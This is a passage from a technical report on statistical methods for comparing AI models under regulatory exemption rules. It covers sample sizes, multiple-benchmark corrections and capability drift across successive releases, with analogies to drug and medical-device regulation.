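The formulas so far treat each question as independent evidence, but many tests contain groups of related questions, such as ten questions about one passage. If a new model does better than the reference model on one of those questions, it will probably do better on several others, because they all test comprehension of the same passage.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. If each group has g questions and the correlation within groups is ρ:

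design effect = 1 + (g − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 500 questions form 50 groups of 10, and the question-by-question differences between the models have a correlation of 0.2 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the standard error rises by a factor of √2.8, from 1.9 to about 3.3 points. The 90% interval for the new model's lead widens from [−0.2, 6.2] to [−2.4, 8.4] points. The test is then as informative as one with about 180 independent questions.

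The evaluator needs more passages, because more questions about the same 50 would not help much. Even with unlimited questions about those passages, the standard error would stay at about 2.7 points.

In 2024 Miller measured how much the correlation between questions about the same passage increases the standard error of scores for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a single model's score was 3.05 times the uncorrected figure. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times. The effect on a comparison is smaller if both models do badly on the same passages, because the shared difficulty cancels out. Evaluators should therefore estimate the correlation from the differences between the models' scores on each question, not from one model's scores.

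*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) has since extended the correction to non-inferiority tests between two models. Its method is intended for medical prediction, where several images may come from one patient, but the same calculation with the direction reversed gives a non-exceedance test. The method also covers measures other than accuracy and estimates the necessary sample size from a small pilot study.

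### The number of questions a non-exceedance test needs

The sample size follows from the rule for passing. A new model passes at the one-sided 5% level if its observed lead is below M − 1.645 × SE, where M is the margin and SE is the standard error. The observed lead varies around the true advantage, D. For the model to pass 80% of the time, the highest lead that passes must be 0.84 standard errors above D:

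M − D = (1.645 + 0.84) × SE

The standard error is √(V / n), where V is the variance of the question-by-question difference. Solving for n gives:

n = 6.18 × V / (M − D)²

In the running example, the models differ on 19% of the questions, so V is about 0.19. If the models are truly equal and the margin is 5 points, n = 6.18 × 0.19 / 0.05² = 470 questions. If the new model is truly 3 points better, it is only 2 points from the margin, and n rises to about 2,900. The table shows other cases, and its last column uses the earlier assumption about how the variance divides between questions and runs.

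| True gain | Independent questions | Groups of 10, correlation 0.2 | Independent questions, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 470 | 1,300 | 250 |
| 1 point | 730 | 2,100 | 390 |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 3,600 | 680 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 8,200 | 1,500 |
| 4 points | 11,600 | 33,000 | 6,100 |

If the margin is 5 points, a model that has improved by 4 points is within it, but the developer would need a test with a huge number of questions to show this. With most benchmarks, a 5-point margin in practice exempts only models that have improved by at most 1 or 2 points.

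Minor updates need fewer questions because the two versions disagree less often. If they differ on 8% of the questions, V is 0.08 and about 200 questions are enough for an unchanged model. An evaluator has to estimate V before the test, for example from the reference model and its predecessor. If the estimate is too low, the test will have too few questions.

Many tests used to compare leading models have fewer questions than this. The table gives the smallest margin at which an unchanged model would pass 80% of the time, again assuming V is 0.19 for a single run.

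| Test | Questions or tasks | Smallest margin, one run | Smallest margin, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,032 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 500 | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 300 | 6.3 points | 4.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 89 | 11.5 points | 8.1 points |
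| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 75 | 12.5 points | 8.8 points |
| OpenAI's test on its own research bugs | 41 | 16.9 points | 11.9 points |

Harder tests tend to be smaller because experts have to write them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. The tests most relevant to dangerous capabilities therefore often have wide margins of error.

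One defence of small tests is that a model can't solve a very hard task by guessing, so each success counts for more. Wang argues that the usual statistical standards still apply once models pass some tasks and fail others. He suggests that if tests keep getting smaller and harder, evaluators will need to learn more from each task than whether the model passed.

### Ranking six models on MMLU-Pro

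Few claims survived these corrections in a reanalysis of published results, even with 1,497 questions. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small open models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%.

A leaderboard of six models implies that one model is better in each of the 15 possible pairs. Only 5 of the 15 differences were significant at the 5% level, whether the test was paired or unpaired. When Mandujano Reyes corrected for making 15 comparisons, 3 remained significant.

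He then fitted a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability together with the variation between questions and between subjects. It extends Miller's two-model method to any number of models. Two of the three differences remained significant. The third, a 3.8-point gap between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033, so two sound methods gave different results on the same data.

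The mixed model also has to include the right terms. Mandujano Reyes first allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions, and the standard error of a comparison was 1.57 points. Also allowing for differences between questions reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired result. In a separate simulation, he found that such a model can show no grouping when weak grouping is present.

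The surviving claims are only that one model is better than another, not that it is materially better. The 90% interval for the 3.8-point gap is roughly 1.7 to 5.9 points. If a material gap were defined as one of more than 5 points, nearly 1,500 questions would not have been enough to show whether this gap was material, because the interval includes values on both sides of 5.

### Tests with few questions

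All the calculations above assume that an average score roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This assumption works well with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated smaller tests and found that intervals based on it were usually too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Miller's correction for groups of questions also failed on small tests.

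The problem is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Three other methods give sensible answers:

- The Wilson interval, an approximation that remains accurate for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval, which calculates the probabilities exactly, runs from 83% to 100%. It is often wider than necessary.
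- A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely runs from 84% to 99.9%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score. They prefer Bayesian methods for more complicated cases, such as groups of related questions, because an analyst can include the grouping in the calculation.

The normal approximation can overstate the evidence that one model is better than another when the benchmark is small. Suppose that, on a 20-task benchmark, a new model solves three tasks that the reference model fails, and the two models get the same result on each of the other 17. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.03, which suggests a real improvement. An exact test, which considers only the three tasks on which the models differ, gives 0.125. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either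 one, so all three would favour the new model one time in eight.

The approximation is more dangerous in a non-exceedance test because it can pass a model that should not pass. If the two models have the same result on every task in a set of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, and the new model passes however small the margin. An exact calculation shows that the new model could still succeed where the reference model fails on up to 14% of similar tasks, so a 14-point gain remains possible. Ruling out a 5-point gain this way would require the models to have the same result on every task in a set of 59.

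## Correcting for many benchmarks at once

Developers usually test a new model on more than one benchmark. Suppose a developer compares a new model with the reference model on 20 benchmarks of 500 questions each. Any of these comparisons can give a wrong result, and how much an error matters depends on how the regulator combines the results.

### Any benchmark or every benchmark

Under one possible rule, a model needs a new assessment if it is significantly better than the reference model on any benchmark. An unchanged model has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each superiority test. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

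1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives figures for drug trials, where the usual one-sided level for each test is 2.5%. The family-wise rate is then about 5% with two independent outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten.

Another possible rule exempts a model only if it passes a non-exceedance test on every benchmark, which is one way to apply the EU Code's condition that "all" scores stay level. The regulator then doesn't need to correct the error rate for the number of benchmarks. To be wrongly exempted, a model with a material gain on any benchmark would have to pass the test on that benchmark, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are.

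The cost is a loss of power. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all 20 is:

0.90^20 = 12%

Statisticians call the any-benchmark rule a union-intersection test. Its overall null hypothesis is that all the individual null hypotheses are true, so rejecting any one of them is enough to reject the overall null. The every-benchmark rule is an intersection-union test. Its overall null hypothesis is that at least one individual null hypothesis is true, so the analyst must reject all of them to reject the overall null. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, describes the two rules as "or" and "and" combinations.

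Both figures are less extreme if the tests' errors are correlated, because false alarms then tend to occur together, and so do passes. The table compares independent tests with tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Outcome for an unchanged model | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm in 20 superiority tests | 64% | 34% |
| Passes all 20 non-exceedance tests | 12% | 48% |

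Mandujano Reyes found the same effect in a simulation of four equally good models. Comparing every pair takes six tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm 26% of the time. The simulated rate was 19%, because tests that share a model are not independent.

Correlated scores alone do not produce this effect. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help beyond what a user asked for, also examined 16 models on six existing benchmarks. Scores were significantly correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of these benchmarks, even after a strict correction, so models that do well on one tend to do well on others. But if two benchmarks use separate questions, luck in the choice of questions on one is unrelated to luck on the other. The errors become correlated when the benchmarks share questions, a prompt or a grader. A regulator who has not measured the correlation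 between errors should plan with the figures that assume independence.

Power falls quickly when every test must succeed. According to the FDA, two independent tests with 80% power each both succeed 64% of the time, and each needs about 90% power for an 80% chance that both succeed. For the same chance of passing 20 benchmarks, each test needs 98.9% power. At a margin of 5 points, an unchanged model then needs about 1,200 questions per benchmark, compared with 470 for a single benchmark.

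A developer might ask for a looser significance level in each test to make up for the lost power. Drug companies have asked for 6% or 7% instead of 5%, and the FDA refuses. A looser level would make it easier for a model with one dangerous improvement to pass the only test that could reveal it.

The every-benchmark rule also needs a fixed list of benchmarks. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), an early guideline from what is now the European Medicines Agency, requires no correction when every result must succeed, because the company cannot pick the best one. If a developer could instead run five independent biology benchmarks and submit whichever result it liked, a model exactly 5 points better would have a 23% chance of passing at least one non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin.

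### How the corrections work

Suppose superiority tests in four areas give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. The table shows each procedure's cutoff and whether the analyst rejects the null hypothesis of no improvement.

| Area | p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.004 | 0.05: yes | 0.0125: yes | 0.0125: yes | 0.0125: yes |
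| Biology | 0.015 | 0.05: yes | 0.0125: no | 0.0167: yes | 0.025: yes |
| Persuasion | 0.03 | 0.05: yes | 0.0125: no | 0.025: no | 0.0375: yes |
| AI research | 0.2 | 0.05: no | 0.0125: no | Not tested | 0.05: no |
| Rejections | | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% equally among the tests. It works however the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of error. An analyst can also divide the 5% unequally, giving more to the areas that matter most, but has to fix the shares in advance.

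Holm's method also limits the family-wise error rate to 5% but rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05 / 4, 0.05 / 3, 0.05 / 2 and 0.05, rejecting null hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its cutoff. The cutoff can rise because, if the first rejection was correct, at most three null hypotheses can still be true.

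The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls a different error rate, the false discovery rate. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences that used the method, defines this rate as the expected proportion of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. The analyst compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × 1 / m, the next with 0.05 × 2 / m, and so on. They then find the largest p-value at or below its cutoff and reject the corresponding hypothesis, along with all those with smaller p-values. In the example, the persuasion result qualifies because its p-value of 0.03 is below its cutoff of 0.05 × 3 / 4 = 0.0375.

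The false discovery rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the analysis. An analyst who makes 20 rejections at a 5% rate should expect about one to be wrong, but in any one analysis the number could be zero or four. The method is guaranteed to control the rate when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. In *ProactBench*, one part of the new test correlated significantly with three of the six existing benchmarks under Benjamini-Hochberg but with none under Holm. The false discovery rate suits a regulator choosing which areas to investigate, since one wasted investigation among several useful ones does little harm. The family-wise error rate is more relevant if a single rejection triggers a full assessment, because even one false alarm would then be expensive.

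A fixed-sequence procedure avoids dividing the 5%. The analyst decides the order of the tests in advance and runs each one at 5%, but stops at the first result that isn't significant. Testing the four areas in the order of the table would give three rejections, while starting with AI research would give none. In the FDA's example, the company can't claim success on the second outcome, despite its p-value of 0.001, because the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59.

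Gatekeeping procedures apply this idea to groups of tests. In serial gatekeeping, the analyst tests a second group only if every test in the first group succeeds. In parallel gatekeeping, one success is enough, but the analyst must correct for having several chances in the first group. In a serial procedure with hacking and biology as the first group, both succeed at 5%, so the analyst applies Holm's method to persuasion and AI research. Neither of those succeeds, because their lowest p-value, 0.03, is above 0.025.

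All these methods require a complete count of the tests. *evalci* demonstrates this with nine language models from before 2025, ranked by score on 14,042 MMLU questions. The library corrects for all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. After this correction, three neighbouring pairs are no longer significantly different, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, which are 1.3 points apart.

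A regulator who wants confidence intervals instead of verdicts can widen the intervals so that there is a 95% chance they all contain their true values. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods for this and recommends the Šidák method for samples below 100. For m intervals, the Šidák method sets the error rate of each at 1 − 0.95^(1/m). With four intervals, this is 1.27%, slightly higher than Bonferroni's 1.25%.

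### Primary and co-primary endpoints

Drug companies reduce the number of corrections by ranking a trial's outcomes, called endpoints, before it starts. Primary endpoints decide whether the trial succeeds. Secondary endpoints can support claims of further benefits, but a company normally tests them only after succeeding on the primary ones. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because companies generally don't base conclusions on them.

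When a trial has several primary endpoints, the FDA's advice depends on whether the treatment must succeed on any one of them or on all of them. If a burn treatment could earn approval by either closing wounds faster or reducing scars, the company has two chances to succeed and must correct for them. If the treatment must succeed on every endpoint, they are co-primary endpoints, and the company tests each one at the full significance level. The FDA advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, because requiring success on all of them reduces the trial's power.

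The ACHIEVE II trial of ubrogepant, a migraine drug, had two co-primary endpoints: freedom from pain after two hours and absence of the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. According to *Ubrogepant*, the 50 mg dose succeeded on both. Pain disappeared in 21.8% of patients, compared with 14.3% on placebo, and the other symptom disappeared in 38.9%, compared with 27.4% (p = 0.01 for both).

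The 25 mg dose succeeded on only one of the two endpoints. *CGRP Receptor Antagonists and 5-HT1F Receptor Agonist in the Treatment of Migraine* reports that 20.7% of patients on this dose were free of pain (p = 0.0285) and 34.1% were free of the other symptom (p = 0.0711). Both results were better than the placebo's, but the dose missed the joint standard. If the company had needed only one success, the pain result might have been enough.

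The non-exceedance tests in the every-benchmark rule are like co-primary endpoints, except that the developer has to show that the model made no material gain on any benchmark. A model that narrowly fails one test would lose its exemption, just as the 25 mg dose missed the joint standard.

### When a correction protects the developer

Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis. In a drug trial, this protects patients from a company that tests many outcomes and advertises the one that looks best by chance. When the null hypothesis is that a model has not improved, the same correction protects the developer from false alarms but makes real improvements easier to miss.

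If every comparison in the 20-benchmark example has the standard error of 1.94 points used earlier, an uncorrected test detects a true gain of 5 points on one benchmark 82% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.25%. This raises the observed lead needed for rejection from 3.2 points to 5.4 and reduces the chance of detecting the gain to 41%. A developer could reduce that chance further by adding irrelevant benchmarks, and with 100 benchmarks in total it is 24%.

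Drug regulators recognise this problem in safety data. EMEA considers a correction "counterproductive" when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks. ICH E9, which the FDA publishes for American companies, says a missed effect is "usually of more concern" than a false alarm when companies test for harm. But in its 2022 guidance, the FDA expects companies to correct for multiple tests if they planned formal tests of safety outcomes. A company should not be able to test for ten side effects, for example, and advertise its drug as safer based on the most favourable result.

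A regulator could make the same distinction, applying corrections to claims that benefit the developer but not to warnings. But if every uncorrected warning led to a full assessment, 64% of unchanged models would need one. Regulators can reduce this burden in several ways, which affect safety differently.

Reversing the null hypothesis answers the objection directly, because the developer must then rule out a material gain on every benchmark. With only 500 questions per benchmark, however, an unchanged model passes each non-exceedance test 82% of the time but passes all 20 only about 2% of the time, so the rule would fail almost all the unchanged models it was intended to spare.

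Grouping benchmarks by risk area makes the rule more practical. The EU's Code grants relief separately for each systemic risk, and its text in *AI Act Documents* requires benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to that risk. Suppose four of the 20 benchmarks are general and the other 16 are split evenly among four risks. Relief for cyberattacks then depends on eight tests. If each test has 90% power, an unchanged model passes all eight 43% of the time, compared with 12% for all 20. A model that fails a general benchmark would still lose relief in all four areas.

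Separate decisions also create more opportunities for a wrong exemption. If the errors were independent, a model with a material gain in all four areas could have up to a 19% chance of being wrongly exempted from assessment in at least one. To limit this chance to 5%, a regulator would have to run the tests in each area at 1.25%. The regulator should also define the groups in advance, as Piccolo and colleagues did when they corrected for multiple tests separately for each of their hypotheses. Otherwise, a developer could move an unfavorable result into whichever group suited it.

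Naming one primary benchmark in advance removes the need for a correction, and ICH E9 recommends a similar approach where possible. It works best if the benchmark covers the whole danger, as a realistic test of a complete cyberattack might. But a developer could train its model to avoid improving on that benchmark, and a jump on any other would not count. Ranking benchmarks would also be unsafe if a regulator ignored a worrying secondary result after a reassuring primary one. EMEA says that regulators may refuse to license a drug if deaths rise, even if deaths were outside the formal testing plan. A large gain on a secondary benchmark should likewise trigger further work.

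The most efficient approach is to screen all the benchmarks and then test only those that get flagged more thoroughly. ICH E9 describes p-values used this way as a "flagging device". In a hypothetical design, the regulator runs superiority tests on all 20 benchmarks at a deliberately loose 20% significance level. For each flagged benchmark, the developer must pass a non-exceedance test with about 1,200 new questions and a 5-point margin. The table compares this design with the alternatives.

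| Procedure | Questions for an unchanged model | Unchanged model needs assessment | Benchmark with a 5-point gain raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant gain, uncorrected | 10,000 | 64% | 18% |
| Any significant gain, Bonferroni | 10,000 | 5% | 59% |
| Non-exceedance on every benchmark | 23,500 | 20% | 5% |
| Loose screen, then non-exceedance where flagged | About 14,700 | 4% | 9% |

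The two-stage design uses about 37% fewer questions than running non-exceedance tests on every benchmark, and it sends fewer unchanged models to assessment. It misses somewhat more gains of exactly 5 points, but it would almost never miss a gain of 8. The second stage needs new questions because reusing the old answers would repeat the lucky lead of any benchmark flagged by chance.

### Averaging the benchmarks

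Another way to avoid multiple tests is to average the scores from all the benchmarks and test only the average. If the 20 comparisons are independent and each has a standard error of 1.94 points, the standard error of the average is 1.94 / √20 = 0.43 points.

Testing the average score across benchmarks is a good way to detect small improvements spread over many areas. If a new model gains 1.5 points on every benchmark, a superiority test on the average detects this about 97% of the time. Separate tests with Bonferroni's correction have only a 35% chance of detecting a gain on at least one benchmark, although both methods have the same 5% false alarm rate.

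A test on the average score is poor at detecting a jump in a single area. Suppose the new model gains 20 points on a virology benchmark and nothing on the other 19 benchmarks. The average rises by 1 point, and the upper end of its 90% interval is 1.7 points, so the model easily passes a non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin. If the model also lost 1 point on each of the other benchmarks, the average would hardly change. Even a rise from 0% to 100% in virology would add only 5 points to the average.

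Even with a smaller margin, the average can miss a gain on a single benchmark. A 5-point gain on one of 20 benchmarks raises the average by 0.25 points, which is less than the average's standard error. Giving virology more weight would help detect a jump in virology but would make the average less sensitive to a jump in hacking. Combined scales have the same weakness, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's estimate of a model's overall capability from many benchmarks.

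In Piccolo and colleagues' comparison of emotion classifiers, a small average difference concealed large differences on individual datasets. Across ten datasets, three models that had received no training for the task scored about 1 point lower on average than a model fine-tuned on each dataset. But they led by 13 to 16 points on a dataset of German Reddit posts and trailed by 17 to 22 points on an English one. For one of the three, Jev, the researchers estimated that its score on a new dataset could plausibly be from 22 points worse to 20 points better than the fine-tuned model's.

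Drug trials have the same problem with composite endpoints, which count whichever of several events happens first. In the RENAAL trial of a kidney treatment, the composite combined death, kidney failure and a doubling of a substance in the blood that indicates kidney damage. The doubling made up 52% of the first events, kidney failure 19% and deaths 29%. The FDA asks companies to report each component separately, including events that happen after the first one, because an improvement in a less important component can outweigh harm in a more important one. Benda likewise warns that a single pooled test can't support separate conclusions about its parts.

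A regulator can still use an average if the model also has to pass a separate test in each dangerous area. Because the model must pass all of these tests, adding the average doesn't require a correction. EMEA suggests that companies using a composite endpoint state in advance how large an increase in the most serious events the trial could rule out. Similarly, an AI developer would have to state before testing how large a gain in virology or hacking its tests could rule out, whatever the average.

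## Successive releases and repeated testing

The tests described so far compare one new model with one reference model. But developers release models in series, and a rule that works for each comparison can fail over the whole series.

### Eight small steps

In a hypothetical example, assessors examine a model that scores 50% on a test. Its developer then releases eight more models, each truly 3 points better than the last, and compares each with its predecessor using a non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin. With 10,000 questions per comparison, there is about a 99% chance that all eight models pass. If they do, the developer will have found no jump, even though the eighth model scores 74%, which is 24 points above the only model that was assessed.

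All eight verdicts are correct. Each model was less than 5 points better than its predecessor, so even a perfectly precise test would have passed it. The problem is that each model that passes becomes the reference model for the next one. If the regulator had to prove a material jump, the developer wouldn't need a large test to pass, because with 500 questions per comparison there is a 97% chance that none of the eight tests would detect one.

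Drug regulators know this problem as biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials. Careless trials speed it up. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials, not only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

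Drift is the expected result of normal AI development, because developers try to make each model better than the last. Drug companies, by contrast, don't usually try to make each drug slightly worse.

### Chains in US device clearance

Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a company can sell a new medical device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The company rarely needs a clinical trial, and the predicate may have reached the market through the same process.

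In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. By their count, 97% of the earlier devices in these chains descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when companies did not have to prove that such products were safe. Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from meshes that manufacturers had since recalled for serious design or material flaws.

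A mesh descended from a recalled device may not share its flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that inherited flaws are hard to measure. But the chains show how far a product can get from the last real evidence. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test for tumour origin whose predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders. That software's predicate was a screening test for illegal drugs.

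A company can also combine features from several predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a metal hip implant that reached the market without clinical testing because each of three features had its own predicate. The manufacturer later had to recall the implant because it shed particles.

Most medical devices that use AI now enter the market through the 510(k) process. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 159 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 came through 510(k). Their main predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, and 97% of those predicates had also come through 510(k).

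### Approval policies for changing algorithms

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how different approval rules would handle a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. An automatic policy accepts a version if it improves sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) without lowering the other by more than 5 points.

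Two of the policies, Reset and Baseline, use an ordinary test at the 5% level. Reset compares each version with the last one approved, and Baseline compares it with the original. Two stricter policies, BAC and BABR, compare each version with all earlier approved versions and limit errors over the whole series. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. BABR also increases the allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark version.

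The table gives average sensitivity over 50 simulated runs. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final version | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and recover: final version | Each proposal is 4 points better: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Falls to chance level | 71.1% | 79.0% |
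| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Reset allowed biocreep in the first simulation. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the company alternated which measure got worse, so both eventually fell by about 7 points. Baseline prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because once the program had become much better than the original, a new version could lose most of that improvement and still pass.

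Only BAC and BABR limited the harm in both cases. When every proposal was a real improvement, they ended with versions about as good as those under the looser policies but took longer to approve them, so average sensitivity over the period was 1 to 4 points lower.

Baseline's weakness matters less for a rule about dangerous capabilities. The equivalent problem would arise if successive AI models became much weaker than the reference model and then recovered. Regaining a level of ability that assessors have already examined creates little new danger, so a fixed reference model works better for judging capabilities than for judging the quality of a medical device.

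The simulations assume that later patients resemble earlier ones. When the versions' relative performance changed over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a program that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies policies for such shifts. AI evaluators have a similar problem when new tools mean that an old benchmark measures less accurately what models can do.

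Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance over the period. They suggest that a fully automatic approach may not be the best solution, and that experts could, for example, carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. The FDA now lets companies agree on a plan for future changes, but Almarie and colleagues found such plans for only 17% of the AI devices authorized in 2024.

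### Three remedies

The table applies several rules to the eight-release example, assuming perfect measurement and a 5-point margin.

| Rule | Releases that need a full assessment | Largest gain over an assessed model that escapes assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the predecessor | None | 24 points |
| Compare with the last fully assessed model | 2nd, 4th, 6th and 8th | 3 points |
| Add up gains since the last full assessment | 2nd, 4th, 6th and 8th | 3 points |
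| Compare with the predecessor, but assess every fourth release | 4th and 8th | 9 points |

The simplest remedy is to compare each new model with the last fully assessed one, which remains the reference until a newer model has been through the whole assessment. The developer has to keep the old model, or at least its answers to each question, and the test must still be hard enough to separate models several releases apart.

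A cumulative allowance helps when the old model is no longer available. If every model answers the same questions, the gains of successive releases add up exactly to the latest model's lead over the reference model, so the allowance and a direct comparison give the same result. If each comparison uses new questions, the errors accumulate, and after four releases the standard error of the total is twice that of a single comparison. A cautious regulator could therefore deduct the upper end of each 90% interval from the allowance instead of the observed gain. With 500 questions, a release with no observed gain would use up 3.2 of the 5 points, and a second such release would exceed the allowance. This would give developers a reason to run larger tests.

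Periodic assessment alone gives weaker protection because the gain it allows between assessments depends on the speed of progress. If each release gained 6 points, 18 points could accumulate before the next assessment. Of the three remedies, however, only periodic assessment can find dangers that the benchmarks miss. A regulator should combine a fixed reference model with a time limit.

### Whether the EU Code allows chains

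Under Appendix 2.1 of the European Commission's Code, a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. This prevents a chain of exemptions only if a model that used the exemption for similarly safe models does not count as having "completed" the full assessment.

The better reading is that an exempted model has not completed the full assessment. If its reference model loses that status, Appendix 2.2 may require the developer to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that those parts are still incomplete. Under this reading, every new model needs a reference model that either completed the full assessment or predates the Code. The eight-release chain would then stop at the second release if the 3-point gain counted as minor and the 6-point gain did not.

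A developer could argue the opposite, that it completed everything that applied to its model. An exempted model still goes through all four steps of the full assessment, from identifying risks to adding any necessary safeguards, and the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for the analysis. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating that a model exempted for a given risk can't serve as a reference model for that risk.

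The route for older models resembles the treatment of pre-1976 meshes, because it accepts a model that may never have had a full assessment. The damage is limited because no more models can join this group, and its members become less useful as models improve, since a new model qualifies only if it exceeds them by no more than a minor amount. The route therefore mainly lets through models at about the level of the best ones from mid-2025. However, if exempted models could also serve as references, a chain could start with one of these older models and continue without any model in it ever having a full assessment.

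The Code also lets a developer use a different reference model for each risk, much as the makers of the hip implant used a different predicate for each feature. A new model might match one older model at hacking and another at manipulation, and so make possible an attack that needs both. The developer should catch this when checking for materially different risk scenarios, but only if it considers the combination.

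The Code also doesn't provide a periodic check for exempted models. Developers must normally send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models every six months, based on a full assessment. A model that counts as similarly safe for every identified risk is exempt from this requirement too.

### Stopping at a favourable result

Developers also test the same model repeatedly. The Code requires lighter evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computation.

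Suppose a new model is exactly 5 points better than the reference model, so it should fail a non-exceedance test with a 5-point margin. The developer asks 100 questions and checks the result. If the model fails, the developer asks another 100 and checks the combined results, up to a total of 500 questions. Each check alone has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 13%. The chance rises because the developer stops after a lucky result but dilutes an unlucky one with more questions.

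Group-sequential tests, which drug companies use to check trials in progress, correct for this by making each check harder to pass. Pocock's method requires the same strength of evidence at every check, here 2.12 standard errors instead of 1.645. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. The table gives the highest observed lead, in points, at which the new model would pass each check, using the variance from the 500-question example.

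| Questions so far | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | −4.2 | −12.0 |
| 200 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 300 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 400 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

O'Brien–Fleming suits a developer who expects to need all 500 questions, because the early checks make the final test only slightly stricter. Pocock gives a better chance of stopping early.

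Both methods originally required equally spaced checks. Alpha spending removes that restriction. Before the test, the analyst chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% error rate the test may use by any point. A simple function releases it in proportion to the data collected, so 1% is available by question 100 and 3% by question 300. The developer can then add or move checks, as long as the results so far don't influence their timing.

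None of these methods allows a developer to pool answers from different stages of training. A model usually improves as training continues, so answers from its earlier versions make the current one look weaker than it is. To rule out a material jump, the developer should restart the test on the finished model.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

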